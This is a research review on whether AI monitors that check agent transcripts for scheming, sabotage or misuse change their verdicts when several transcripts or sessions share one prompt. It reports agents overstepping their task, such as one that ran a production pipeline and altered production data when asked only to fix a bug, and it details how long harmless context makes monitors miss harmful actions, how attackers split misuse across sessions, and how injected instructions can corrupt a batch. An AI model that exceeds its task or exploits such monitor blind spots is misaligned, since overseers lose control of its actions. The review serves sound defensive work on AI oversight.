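No one appears to have published a test of whether a monitor's verdict on one agent transcript depends on the other transcripts in its prompt. Most published monitors read one transcript at a time, so their developers had no reason to run such a test. The closest measurements show that monitors miss harmful actions more often when the prompt also contains a lot of unrelated activity. They do not show whether a monitor would judge a transcript differently after reading one that showed worse behavior.

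### One transcript per call

AI companies have monitors review the transcripts of their internal agents and pass suspicious activity to human reviewers, as GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes.

Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) compares 16 models as monitors on 2,904 transcripts of AI coding sessions. Each call gave the model one full transcript and a rubric for one kind of failure, such as exposed credentials or deletions that the user had not authorised. The model explained its reasoning and gave a severity score from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic, irreversible harm). An operator can choose a cut-off score for raising an alarm.

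Apollo Research made the transcripts by having a model insert failures into real sessions. A more elaborate pipeline of several models, which was told what the failure was, then set a reference severity. Claude Opus 4.8 came closest to the reference ranking, with a correlation of 0.90. Because the reference came from language models, the correlation measures agreement with the pipeline more than correctness.

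Strong judges still disagreed about some transcripts. In one session, an agent that was only supposed to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline, which changed production data. The reference severity was 8, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it 2, Opus 4.8 gave it 5 and GPT-5.5 gave it 7. With a cut-off of 7, only GPT-5.5 of these three would have raised an alarm. On short texts, neighbours changed the most decisions when the items were ambiguous, so cross-contamination seems most likely in transcripts like this one.

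An academic monitor works in much the same way. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) looked for scheming, in which an agent deceives people about its actions while pursuing goals they would not endorse. Their monitor sees the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the results, but not the agent's private reasoning. It writes out its reasoning about one transcript at a time, then gives that transcript a suspicion score from 1 to 10. They tested it on 7,500 transcripts from five environments in which agents ran real code. In half of the transcripts, a program confirmed that the agent had completed a harmful side task.

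Monitors also need a threshold for acting on a score. In METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), the monitor scores each transcript from 0 to 1, and the researchers set the threshold to flag 5% of innocent runs. That threshold is valid only if transcripts are judged in the same arrangement as when it was set. Several judges of online comments became more lenient when they read comments in batches. If a monitor did the same with transcripts, the old threshold would flag fewer than 5% of innocent runs and would probably miss more harmful ones.

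Other monitors judge one action at a time. *ScopeJudge* (2026) studies a judge that decides whether an agent testing a computer system's security may make its next tool call. The judge's context ranges from only its policy and the proposed call to the full transcript so far. In *Counsel* (2026), a judge evaluates each of an agent's steps using the information the agent had, but does not see its own verdicts on earlier steps, so those verdicts cannot influence later ones. The text of earlier steps can still influence the judge, but often it should. For example, whether an agent may delete a folder depends on what the user asked for.

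Batching long transcripts would save little money. If the instructions take up 1,000 tokens, batching 25 posts of 25 tokens each would cut the total input by 94%. Batching 25 transcripts of 21,800 tokens each, the median length in one of Storf and colleagues' data sets, would cut it by only 4%. If an operator first condensed each transcript into a 300-token summary, batching 25 summaries would cut the input by 74%. Operators therefore have more reason to batch summaries than full transcripts, unless they want a monitor to read many sessions together.

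### Adding activity from other sessions

Transcripts of coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens, but monitor test sets rarely contain any longer than 100,000. In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger (2026) tested whether monitors get worse as transcripts grow. They asked Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro whether a transcript contained a harmful action, and adjusted the prompts so that each model flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts.

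In one test, Martin and Roger took MonitorBench transcripts, in which agents take harmful actions such as disabling a firewall, and joined them to clean transcripts of unrelated coding sessions. When 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came first, the monitoring models missed the harmful actions 2 to 30 times as often as in the original transcripts.

Another test added one obviously harmful command to an otherwise clean session. The models caught these commands much less often in long transcripts than in short ones, and least often when the command was near the middle. They showed a similar weakness on MonitorBench transcripts. With 500,000 tokens before the transcript and 100,000 after it, detection fell to 5% for a model without extended reasoning. It fell much less for Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning. More reasoning usually helped, but it did not help GPT-5.4 on MonitorBench transcripts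 preceded by harmless activity.

Earlier work found the same general weakness outside monitoring. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) found that models did worse as the input grew, even on simple tasks such as copying a series of repeated words. All three of Martin and Roger's models now have successors, which may do better.

Martin and Roger also tried several remedies:

- **More frequent checks.** They ran the monitor on the transcript up to successive actions, so that each harmful action was near the end of at least one input. Detection improved as the checks became more frequent.
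- **Reminders.** After every tool call, they inserted a reminder to look for harmful actions. This helped with the obvious commands, but not with the subtler MonitorBench actions when 300,000 tokens of other activity came before and after.
- **Training.** They trained GPT-4.1 on artificial examples with one harmful line in a real transcript. It did much better on new cases of the same kind, but showed no statistically significant improvement on MonitorBench transcripts with harmless activity in front.

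Frequent checks require a lot of reading if the monitor starts from the beginning each time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that the amount of text such a monitor reads grows with the square of the number of messages. In a session of 100 equally long messages, checking after every message means reading 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 messages, while a monitor that reads each message once reads 100. Checking after every tenth message reduces the total from 5,050 to 550.

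### Why this is dilution

Martin and Roger surrounded the harmful action in their tests with activity from unrelated sessions, so their prompts look a little like batches of transcripts. They varied the amount and position of this added activity, but it was always harmless. To detect cross-contamination, they would have needed to keep the length the same and compare harmless surroundings with suspicious ones. Their monitors also gave one verdict on the whole input, so there were no earlier verdicts on neighbouring transcripts to influence it.

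The extra misses could still come partly from assimilation, if a long stretch of ordinary work makes a suspicious action look ordinary too. The monitor prompt in *Back to Basics* (2026) guards against this by having the monitor score any transcript in which it finds deception or malicious intent as if the transcript contained nothing else.

When the models missed an obvious command, the better explanation is that they overlooked it. They could identify such a command when the transcript stopped immediately after it, even though all the earlier harmless work was still in the prompt, so that work had evidently not persuaded them that the command was acceptable. The misses on subtler MonitorBench actions are harder to explain, because harmless activity before those actions was enough to increase them.

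Martin and Roger did not test the reverse situation, in which an innocent transcript shares a prompt with harmful ones. Assimilation would be a reason to expect more false alarms there, but dilution would not.

### Academic papers checked in batches

A study of document checking reports a much steeper decline, but its design makes the cause unclear. Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, planted three errors in each of 150 academic papers. One was a misspelling, one reversed the meaning of a claim, and one was an absurdity, such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain". They asked the free version of Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the errors in 60 of these papers.

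| Condition | Papers in each batch | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Single papers | 1 and 1 | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Small batches | 7 and 3 | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Large batches | 8, in each of six batches | 4 of 144 (2.8%) |

In the large batches, the model also reported errors that were not in any of the papers, including "telepathic squirrel" and "quantum-powered toaster". It gave page numbers and supposed original wording for them, so its false reports looked just like its correct ones.

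The drop from 60% to 2.8% is weaker evidence against large batches than it looks. Each "large" batch contained only eight papers, one more than the bigger of the two "small" batches, in which the model found 15 of the 21 errors (71%). One extra paper can hardly explain a fall from 71% to 2.8%. Parekh and colleagues describe detection as collapsing at 48 papers, but that is the total across all six large batches.

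A more likely cause is that the model never read many of the papers. The prompts contained web addresses, so the model had to fetch the papers itself. If fetching failed without an error message, the model would have had no text to check, which would also explain the invented findings. Parekh and colleagues call this the study's main confound and recommend repeating the test with the papers' text in the prompt.

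Even if every paper had loaded, bigger batches would have meant longer inputs, so the study could not have separated the effect of batch size from that of input length. It also used one model and ran each condition once. Its two small batches gave very different results, 71% and 33%. The phrase "dolphin choir" accounted for 37 of the 60 absurd errors, so finding it in one paper may have helped the model find it in the next. Testing separability requires at least placing the same paper with two different sets of neighbours, which the study did not do.

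### Several transcripts in one prompt

Some systems give a judge two or more agent transcripts at once, usually to compare them. In *AgentLens* (2026), a judge compares two agents' attempts at the same task. It relies mainly on a separate earlier review of each transcript, and uses the transcripts themselves to check details such as a particular tool call. The paper says this reduces position bias. *BabelJudge* (2026) warns that position bias and the other biases of judges that compare texts also apply to comparisons of agent transcripts. It proposes testing such judges by showing them a correct transcript and a damaged copy in both orders.

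Another system solves visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark by generating several candidate solutions and giving a judge the reasoning behind all of them in one prompt. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) acknowledges that the candidates were in the same order in all three of the judge's runs. Agreement between the runs therefore can't show that the order made no difference.

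The closest evidence that neighbouring items actually influence each other comes from step-by-step solutions rather than agents' actions. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a way to find the first wrong step in each of several solutions. The method joins the solutions into one text, marks a possible first error in each, and uses a language model to calculate how well the marks fit. The score could become misleadingly high when every solution was marked at the same step, wherever the real errors were. The paper attributes this to the model treating earlier solutions and their marks as examples. This resembles assimilation through the verdict channel, although the method, not the model, supplied the marks.

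Agent transcripts also contain text that outsiders wrote, such as web pages and files the agent opened. *ScopeJudge* calls the share of a judge's input that an attacker might control its prompt-injection surface. In a batch, that surface includes the neighbouring transcripts. Xie and Alanwar cite Yue and Yao (2025), who found that instructions planted in one item can corrupt a model's answers to others. Such an attack would be deliberate cross-contamination, and an ordinary test with random neighbours would not find it.

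### The missing experiment

Researchers could fill the gap by adapting the design that Xie and Alanwar used for short texts. The main difficulty is changing what the neighbouring transcripts are like without changing how much text the monitor reads.

The test needs borderline transcripts as well as clear ones. Storf and colleagues' collection has reliable labels, but its harmful side tasks are blatant by design, and the researchers removed the 49% of attempts that failed. Apollo Research's method could supply sessions of intermediate severity. Batches would have to be small. Five transcripts of 21,800 tokens each make a prompt of 109,000 tokens, but 25 would make one of 545,000, long enough that dilution could obscure any other effect.

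Inserting failures into real sessions gives two versions of each neighbouring transcript, one clean and one with a failure. The researchers could show a target transcript alongside four clean neighbours, then show it again with the failure versions of the same four. The neighbours' subject and length would stay almost the same.

The neighbours must not provide evidence about the target, so they should come from different users, codebases and tasks. That may not be enough, because if the same AI model produced all the transcripts, sabotage in one is a legitimate reason to suspect the others. To avoid this, the neighbours could come from a different model, or the rubric could cover only whether the target transcript contains a particular action.

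Relying on a language model to confirm that the materials are fair would be risky. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) presents a test for monitors of data leaks. Two leading models approved all 40 of its scenarios, but a simple count then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, which gave the answer away. Assigning neighbours to targets at random would prevent this kind of pattern.

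**Controls.** Each target would appear in six prompts. Its slot would be chosen at random and stay the same in the five longer prompts.

| Prompt | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Target alone | Gives the reference verdict |
| Target with software manuals as long as four transcripts | Measures the effect of length |
| Target with four clean neighbours | Baseline for the next three rows |
| The same prompt again | Measures random variation |
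| Target with four other clean neighbours of the same length | Measures the effect of changing neighbours |
| Target with the first four neighbours, now containing failures | Measures the effect of their character |

Another version could ask for a verdict on the target only, leaving just the text channel. The monitors should include recent flagship models that reason before they score.

**Outcome measures.** The average effect of the neighbours' character on the target's score is

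character effect = score with failures in the neighbours − score with clean neighbours.

A positive value means assimilation, and a negative value means contrast. The researchers should also measure the flip rate, minus the flips that occur on reruns of the same prompt, and the share of flags that remain when the neighbours change. They could set the threshold so that the monitor flags 5% of innocent transcripts when it reads them alone, then keep that threshold for batches. They could then measure how batching changes the missed cases and false alarms of a monitor calibrated on single transcripts.

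When the items are transcripts, the monitor can also blame an agent for something that happened in another agent's session in the same batch. A program could find such errors by checking which transcript each command the monitor quotes came from.

The experiment would be affordable. Running the six prompts on 500 targets would involve about as much text as 13,000 transcripts. Apollo Research paid between $0.04 per transcript for Gemini 3 Flash and $0.42 for Opus 4.8, so the total would be roughly $500 to $5,500 for each monitor. If the results varied about as much as Xie and Alanwar's, 500 targets would be enough to estimate an eight-point excess in the flip rate to within about three points.

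## When does judging items together help?

Judging items together makes scores agree better with human ratings when each item is scored several times, alongside different items each time, and the scores are averaged. A monitor also has to combine the contents of many sessions to find misuse that is spread thinly across them. Both methods make the verdict on one item depend on others, so they are worth using only where that dependence does more good than harm.

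### Other answers as a yardstick

Written instructions rarely define the exact line between a dull reply and an engaging one. Human raters work this out partly by reading many replies. *BatchEval* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2024) let GPT-4 do the same by putting ten texts in each prompt. The model analysed all ten, then scored each one, with decimals allowed. *BatchEval* ran five rounds and averaged each text's five scores. After each round, it used the scores so far to form new batches that mixed texts of different quality.

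The experiments covered dialogue replies, whole dialogues, stories and summaries. The method's correlation with human ratings was on average 10.5% higher than that of the best method that scored one text at a time. It also cost 64% as much, although the single-text methods took the average of 20 scores for each text. For dialogue replies, the results depended on which texts were judged together.

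| How GPT-4 saw each reply | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Alone | 0.682 |
| Alone, with scored examples in the prompt | 0.700 |
| With replies of similar quality | 0.671 |
| With random replies | 0.731 |
| With replies of mixed quality | 0.752 |

Batches of texts of similar quality were judged slightly worse than texts scored individually. Yuan and colleagues explain this with batch bias, the gap between the average score in a batch and the average that the same texts receive over all rounds. The gap was smallest in batches of mixed quality. The other texts in a batch therefore seem to help the judge only when they cover the whole range of quality. An operator could easily narrow that range by accident, for example by sorting transcripts by suspicion before batching them.

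The size of the gain also depended on the model. On whole dialogues, the correlation rose from 0.703 to 0.750 for GPT-4 but only from 0.696 to 0.706 for GPT-3.5. Llama-2-13B benefited only from batches of two or three. All these models are now old.

### Why changing the batch helps

Averaging works best when the scores are wrong in different ways. If y is the human rating and a judge gives the same text several scores, then

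(average score − y)² = average of (score − y)² − variance of the scores.

Scoring a text in several batches with different neighbours and averaging the scores can cancel some of a judge's errors. If people rate a text 3, scores of 2 and 4 are each off by one but average to 3, while two scores of 2 average to 2. A judge that sees the same text alone 20 times tends to repeat its mistake, whereas new neighbours push the score in different directions. A perfectly separable judge, whose score for a text doesn't depend on its neighbours, would gain nothing from new ones. Averaging also cannot remove an error that occurs in every batch, such as the general leniency that several of Xie and Alanwar's judges showed when they read comments in batches.

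Yuan and colleagues report that individual scores from batches were also closer to the human ratings, which suggests that comparison helped by itself. A later study, *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* (Korikov, Du and colleagues, 2025), found little sign of this benefit. In that study, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Amazon Nova Pro scored passages from 0 to 3 for their relevance to a search query. The passages came from two public collections and a private collection of legal documents, with 30 or 90 passages per query.

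The table shows results for 90 passages, averaged over the three models and three collections. The measure, area under the precision–recall curve (in per cent), is higher when relevant passages score above irrelevant ones.

| How the model read the 90 passages | One score each | Average of 15 scores |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 35 | 43 |
| Same three batches of 30 every time | 34 | 46 |
| Same batches, new order every time | 34 | 50 |
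| New batches every time | 34 | 50 |
| All 90 together, new order every time | 26 | 45 |

Batches of 30 did no better than single passages when each passage had one score, but they did clearly better with 15 scores, most of all when the order changed between rounds. Across both list lengths there were 18 combinations of model and collection. New batches beat single passages in all 18 when the researchers averaged 15 scores, by 1 to 14 points, but in only four when each passage had one score. The benefit therefore came more from averaging over different contexts than from seeing passages side by side. Changing the order alone did nearly as well as drawing new batches, which fits Xie and Alanwar's finding that the order of the neighbours matters more than which neighbours they are.

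Results were much worse when all 90 passages were in one prompt and each got one score, because the models could barely tell relevant passages from irrelevant ones near the end of the long input.

The gain requires repeated scoring, which uses up the saving that makes batching attractive. On the legal collection, scoring 90 passages individually, once each, takes 90 calls and about 40,000 input tokens with GPT-4o. Fifteen rounds in batches of 30 take 45 calls but about 354,000 tokens. That is still less than the 606,000 tokens needed to score each passage individually 15 times. Operators who already score each item repeatedly should therefore consider batches, but those who want only one score per item should not expect batching to improve it.

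Both studies measured agreement with human labels, and neither reports how often individual verdicts changed with the neighbours.

### Misuse that no single session reveals

Someone who wants an AI model's help with something harmful can split the work into small tasks that look innocent and give them to separate sessions or accounts. A monitor that reads one session at a time may not detect anything suspicious. Brown and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which attackers used Claude this way against about thirty organisations, and Anthropic identified the operation by connecting evidence from separate sessions.

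Asking a monitor to read all traffic together would be far too slow. Brown and colleagues instead designed a system that keeps a running memory of suspicious activity and calls a cross-context monitor only occasionally. It handles each new request as follows:

1. A standard monitor reads the request and the session so far, and gives a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. A second model turns the session into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content.
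3. The system compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster of sessions. It adds the session to the closest cluster, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough.
4. Each cluster keeps its suspicious sessions, without duplicates, sorted by score. The system escalates a request that is suspicious but not bad enough to refuse outright. It also escalates when the highest scores in the cluster add up to more than a set threshold, provided that enough sessions are individually suspicious.
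5. The cross-context monitor reads the request together with the most suspicious sessions in the cluster, and allows or refuses the request.

The fourth step lets weak signals add up. Suppose the system refuses anything that scores above 0.8 and escalates a cluster when its five highest scores total more than 1.5. Five sessions that score 0.4 each would all pass the standard monitor, but their total of 2.0 would trigger a closer look. (These thresholds are invented. The researchers tuned theirs on separate data.)

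The clusters also keep the system fast, because comparing a request with a limited number of cluster centres takes much less work than comparing it with every earlier session. The added delay was negligible for about 99% of traffic, and the remaining requests had to wait for the cross-context monitor.

To test the system, the researchers mixed sessions from simulated cyberattacks into 10 or 100 times as many innocent conversations, mostly from coding agents. Both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025. An attack counted as caught if the system refused any request in it.

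| Innocent conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Innocent conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | With memory | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | With memory | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85% | 9.01% |
| 100 | With memory | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The system with memory also caught campaigns about 30% earlier. Brown and colleagues report that its advantage narrows as innocent traffic grows very large. The figures above don't show this directly, because the comparisons at 10 and 100 innocent conversations per harmful one use different false-alarm rates. They do show that catching about 85% of campaigns meant refusing something in a larger share of innocent conversations, roughly 3% at the lower ratio and 4.3% at the higher one. With 272 harmful conversations among 27,200 innocent ones,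 4.3% is about 1,170 innocent conversations. The standard monitor would have interrupted about 2,450 to catch as many campaigns.

After six people had attacked the system for two months, the researchers found that it also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions. Attackers often reuse variations of a jailbreak, so the monitor could recognise a pattern across sessions. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate stopped rising after the first few thousand tokens.

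History can also help a monitor within one session, but it can make the monitor raise the alarm too early. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* includes harmful tasks that a user has split into innocent-looking requests. On these, a monitor given only the agent's current message reached an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.96 for one that was given the whole conversation and judged the intent behind it. But when each could flag at most 10% of innocent conversations, the monitor with the history raised its first alarm during the harmful part of only 17% of harmful conversations, compared with 33% for the other. It mostly raised the alarm too early. Asking it to judge the agent's current action in light of the history increased the share to 43% and barely changed the AUROC.

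### Reading sessions separately and combining the findings

A system can use evidence from many sessions without ever putting two of them in one prompt. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, start from lists of components that experts consider necessary for particular kinds of harm. A language model reads what the AI produced in one session and marks each component as present or absent. A fixed rule then combines the marks from all of a user's sessions:

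V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₙ,

where v₁ is the row of ones and zeros for the first session, and so on. If one session gives 1000 and another gives 0010, the user's record is 1010, or two of four components. The system flags a user whose record contains a large enough share of the components for any kind of harm.

The language model reads each session alone, so neither the text of other sessions nor the verdicts on them can affect its findings. Repeated sessions add nothing to the record, and neither do innocent ones as long as the model reads them correctly. A reviewer can also see which components led to a flag.

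Isak and Dressman compared three detectors on 336 cases, covering phishing and a homemade incendiary weapon. All three used Gemini 3.5 Flash.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Each session judged alone | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages judged together | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | about 95% |

The last figure follows from Magnet's recall and its overall score of 84.0%. Most of the gain came from using more than one session. Magnet's lead over the joint reading was only three points, or about five attacks if half of the cases were attacks. The difference was larger when one session's messages appeared 25 times and crowded other evidence out of the 20 places. With the repeats, the share of attacks caught fell from 59% to 43% for the joint reading and from 73% to 66% for Magnet.

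Magnet can only find kinds of harm that experts have already broken into components, and Isak and Dressman assume that each attacker uses one account. Its rule also never forgets a mistake. If the model wrongly marks a component in a share q of innocent sessions, the chance that the component is on a user's record after n sessions is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If a system wrongly flags 1% of innocent sessions and these errors are independent, an innocent user has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once in 100 sessions. Heavy users would accumulate these errors fastest. Isak and Dressman added innocent sessions to attackers' histories and found little change in overall performance, but they do not report how often their system flags innocent users with long histories.

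### One long log or a short selection

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared three ways to detect attacks spread over a series of sessions. All three used Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first judged each session alone and raised an alarm if any session broke the agent's rules. The second put every user message from all the sessions into one prompt. The third gave the model at most 50 messages, chosen by a formula that picks out messages unlike those the agent's rules permit.

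The test had 26 attacks and 28 innocent series. Half of the innocent series contained ordinary work. The other half resembled an attack when viewed as a whole, for example because a long run of routine approvals ended with one more request. In a second version, another model reworded the attackers' suspicious sessions until as many as possible looked innocent individually.

| What the model read | Attacks caught | Reworded attacks caught | Ordinary series flagged | Attack-like innocent series flagged |
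|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All messages together | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| A selection of up to 50 | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

Reading the full log instead of each session alone exposed five of the 12 reworded attacks that no single session revealed, but missed six of the 14 that were still visible in a single session. Azarafrooz attributes the misses to dilution by the surrounding harmless work, even though the logs took up less than 15% of what the model could read.

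In this test, both ways of reading sessions together raised fewer false alarms than reading them separately. A request that looks improper by itself may look routine beside the work that led to it, so neighbouring sessions can make an innocent session look less suspicious as well as more. But part of the difference arises because judging sessions separately gives each one a chance to trigger an alarm for the whole series, and the attack series contained more than 20 sessions on average.

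Azarafrooz warns that all these figures are only indicative. With 14 series in a group, the difference between seven and three false alarms could easily be due to chance. The selection also came with its own prompt, which may explain some of its advantage.

### When is a neighbour evidence?

A neighbour is evidence about an item if knowing about it should change the probability that the item deserves a particular verdict. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

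new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing this neighbour if the verdict is yes ÷ chance of seeing it if the verdict is no).

If the ratio in brackets is 1, the neighbour is irrelevant, and any effect it has on the verdict is contamination.

**Unrelated student answers.** A random batch is equally likely to contain a given classmate's answer whether a student's answer is right or wrong. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so the classmate's answer should not change the student's mark.

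**Linked accounts.** Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to an attacker, and a session on one account looks harmless. A second account with the same payment card contains the missing half of a harmful task. If such a match is 200 times as likely when the first account belongs to an attacker than when it doesn't, the odds that it does rise from 1:999 to 200:999, a probability of about 17%. A monitor that ignored the second account would miss most of the available evidence. A 17% probability is a better reason for a closer look than for a ban.

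The strength of this evidence depends on the link. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that the same person controls both accounts, and otherwise the second account is irrelevant, the ratio falls to about

0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 1 = 20.9,

and the probability to about 2%. All of these numbers are invented, but they show why a shared payment card and a shared topic should not count equally. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) relies on a stable identifier such as an account to connect sessions, and suggests stronger identity or payment checks to make this work. Brown and colleagues' system groups sessions by similar content, which lets it connect accounts that share no identifier. It can also connect an attacker with a student who is working on a similar security exercise.

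The yardstick effect in Yuan and colleagues' experiment falls between these two cases. The other replies carry no evidence about the reply being scored, but the judge can learn something about the scale from them. That is useful as long as every item is measured against the same yardstick. If one batch is stronger than another, two equally good replies can receive different scores. This matters more for a student who receives one mark from one batch than for an operator who averages over many batches.

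A linked session can be good evidence that an account belongs to a campaign but no evidence that a particular command in another session deleted a file without permission. If a monitor answers both questions in one prompt, the first answer could influence the second.

Full separability is too strict for a monitor that is supposed to use several sessions, but a weaker condition still makes sense. Adding a related session to the prompt may change the verdict, but adding an unrelated one, or reordering the same sessions with their times still attached, should not. Magnet's combining rule meets this condition, because OR gives the same result in any order and an empty row doesn't change it. The full-log reader in Azarafrooz's test probably did not meet it, since harmless sessions seem to have kept it from noticing attacks that it could have recognised in a single session.

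### Innocent sessions in guilty company

None of these studies measured how often a monitor flags an innocent session because of the sessions grouped with it.

Brown and colleagues came close to measuring how often innocent conversations are refused because of their neighbours, since their traffic mixed innocent conversations with attacks. But their false-alarm rates combine conversations refused because of their cluster with conversations that looked suspicious by themselves. The total was lower than the standard monitor's, but the system could have cleared many innocent conversations and still refused others only because of their neighbours.

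The problem occurred during the two months of attacks on an earlier version, when ambiguous sessions stayed in the clusters' memory too long and caused a high rate of false alarms. The researchers then removed duplicates and showed the cross-context monitor only the most suspicious sessions, but they do not report the false alarm rate before and after the change.

The final version still has features that could influence a verdict unfairly. The cross-context monitor sees the earlier suspicion scores, highest first. Its instructions describe those scores as hints, not proof, and tell it to look for a coherent pattern across sessions. Earlier scores and labels have moved other judges' verdicts in experiments, and nobody has tested whether these instructions prevent that here. The results include a graph showing that the monitor flags harmful requests more often as related activity builds up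 in other sessions. The same graph for innocent requests would be the most useful addition.

Azarafrooz's attack-like innocent series test a related risk, that harmless sessions look malicious when read together. The judge that read the full log raised seven false alarms in 14 such series, but the judge that read sessions separately raised nine, so combining the sessions cannot explain all seven. The test also cannot show whether an attack makes nearby innocent sessions look malicious, because attack series never count towards the false-alarm rate. In addition, when the model recognises an attack, the scoring program automatically treats the innocent messages around it as unflagged.

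The question does not arise in this form in Isak and Dressman's study, because the system flags users rather than sessions. It would arise if several people shared an account, or if the system combined accounts by network address.

Researchers could measure the effect by running each innocent request that the monitor escalated three times: alone, with the sessions from its own cluster, and with equally suspicious sessions from an unrelated cluster. Refusals that occur only with the request's own cluster would show how often innocent people come under suspicion because of shared subject matter. Refusals that also occur with the unrelated cluster, but not when the request is alone, would be contamination. People whose legitimate work resembles an attack, such as security researchers, are the most exposed to both kinds of refusal. Brown and colleagues' prompt includes a warning that its policy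 can block legitimate defensive work.

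## What reduces contamination, and at what cost?

Giving each item its own prompt removes cross-contamination completely, and with cached instructions the extra cost is small unless the items are very short. An attention mask that hides the items and their verdicts from one another can do the same within a single prompt. The other remedies only reduce the problem. Voting, which has been measured most thoroughly, still leaves more than half of the flips after nine runs.

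### Voting over several orders

The order of the neighbours causes most flips, so an operator can judge each batch in several orders and take the majority decision on every item. Lin and colleagues (2024) proposed this as BatchPrompt, and Xie and Alanwar tested it on harm and grading. Their five smaller models judged every batch from two random partitions in nine orders, and the researchers counted how often the two partitions' majority decisions differed.

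| Orders of each batch | Share of flips left | Cost compared with one order |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 71–76% | 3 times |
| 5 | 60–69% | 5 times |
| 9 | 52–60% | 9 times |

After nine orders, the two partitions still gave different decisions on 6.6 to 12.4% of items, compared with 11.0 to 21.9% for single orders.

Part of what remains comes from membership, because a new order never replaces any of the neighbours. Suppose an item gets a yes in 80% of the orders of batch A and in 30% of the orders of batch B. Each extra order makes it more certain that A's majority says yes and B's says no. In general, an item's share of yes votes over m orders varies from batch to batch with variance

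V + G/m,

where V is the variance due to membership and G is the variance due to order and slot. More orders shrink G/m but leave V as it was. According to Xie and Alanwar's threshold model, even an unlimited number of orders would leave different decisions on 4.5 to 8.9% of items.

Even if membership had no effect, voting would reduce flips slowly. Flips grow with the square root of the variance, so averaging nine scores would still leave about a third of them. The model predicts that a majority vote over nine orders would leave more, 42 to 45%, because a vote ignores how far each score was from the cut-off.

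### Voting over different batches

An operator willing to pay for several runs can remove more flips by drawing new batches each time than by reordering the same batch, because new batches change an item's neighbours as well as their order. In Xie and Alanwar's main experiment, majorities over two separate sets of three batches disagreed on 7.6 to 13.7% of items. That is roughly 57 to 71% of the flips between single batches, whereas using three orders of the same batch left 71 to 76%.

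More votes make the decisions more consistent with one another, but they don't necessarily recover the judge's decision on the item alone. If a judge says yes to an item alone but no in 70% of batches, a single batch reproduces the yes 30% of the time, and the majority over many batches almost never does. The majority over fifteen random batches still differed from the single-item decision on 8.4 to 17.8% of items, or 12.6% on average. The average for one batch was 16.0%, so running fifteen times as many batches removed only about a fifth of the disagreement. Some of the majority decisions were better than the single-item ones, but voting over batches is not a cheaper way to reproduce single-item decisions.

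### Moving the cut-off

Some judges are more lenient in batches, and an operator can correct for this by moving the cut-off until batches produce as many yes decisions as single-item judging. This needs only a sample of items judged both ways, with no human labels.

Recalibration helps most where batching has shifted every score in the same direction. It halved the disagreement between the fifteen-batch majority and the single-item decision for the small Gemma-4 on harm, from 17.8 to 8.9%, and reduced it from 17.6 to 9.8% for Granite on harm. Over all ten combinations of model and task, however, the average disagreement fell only from 12.6 to 10.4%. Xie and Alanwar chose each cut-off on the same items they tested it on, so a cut-off chosen on a separate sample would probably do slightly worse.

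Moving a classifier's cut-off changes how many items get a yes, but not how the items rank by score. Recalibration therefore did little for the closed classifier Jev on two collections of Chinese comments, where batching had mostly reordered the comments. The share of decisions that batching changed went from 6.5% to 6.6% on one collection and from 8.9% to 8.6% on the other.

Frohmann and colleagues tried a related correction called CapCal, which adjusts a model's probabilities regardless of what the documents contain. It did not make the untrained Qwen3-4B's selections more stable. The overlap between selections made under different document orders was 0.43 with the correction and 0.44 without it.

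### Mixing the items and changing the prompt

Temkit recommends a fresh conversation for each item. If operators must put many items in one conversation, it advises them to alternate items that probably deserve a yes with items that probably deserve a no. It also tells them to expect some remaining drift, since evenly split histories still shifted verdicts in its experiments. Alternating also requires a good guess at each answer in advance. A monitor that reads mostly innocent sessions would have few suspicious ones to mix in, unless the operator added known examples.

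Changing the instructions has not worked reliably either. In an earlier study of Chinese comments, Xie and Alanwar removed the phrase "read in context" from the question, and separately quoted the comment again inside the question. Neighbouring comments still had an effect in both cases. They also had an effect when the researchers checked that the model could copy the comment word for word, so the model had not simply confused one comment with another.

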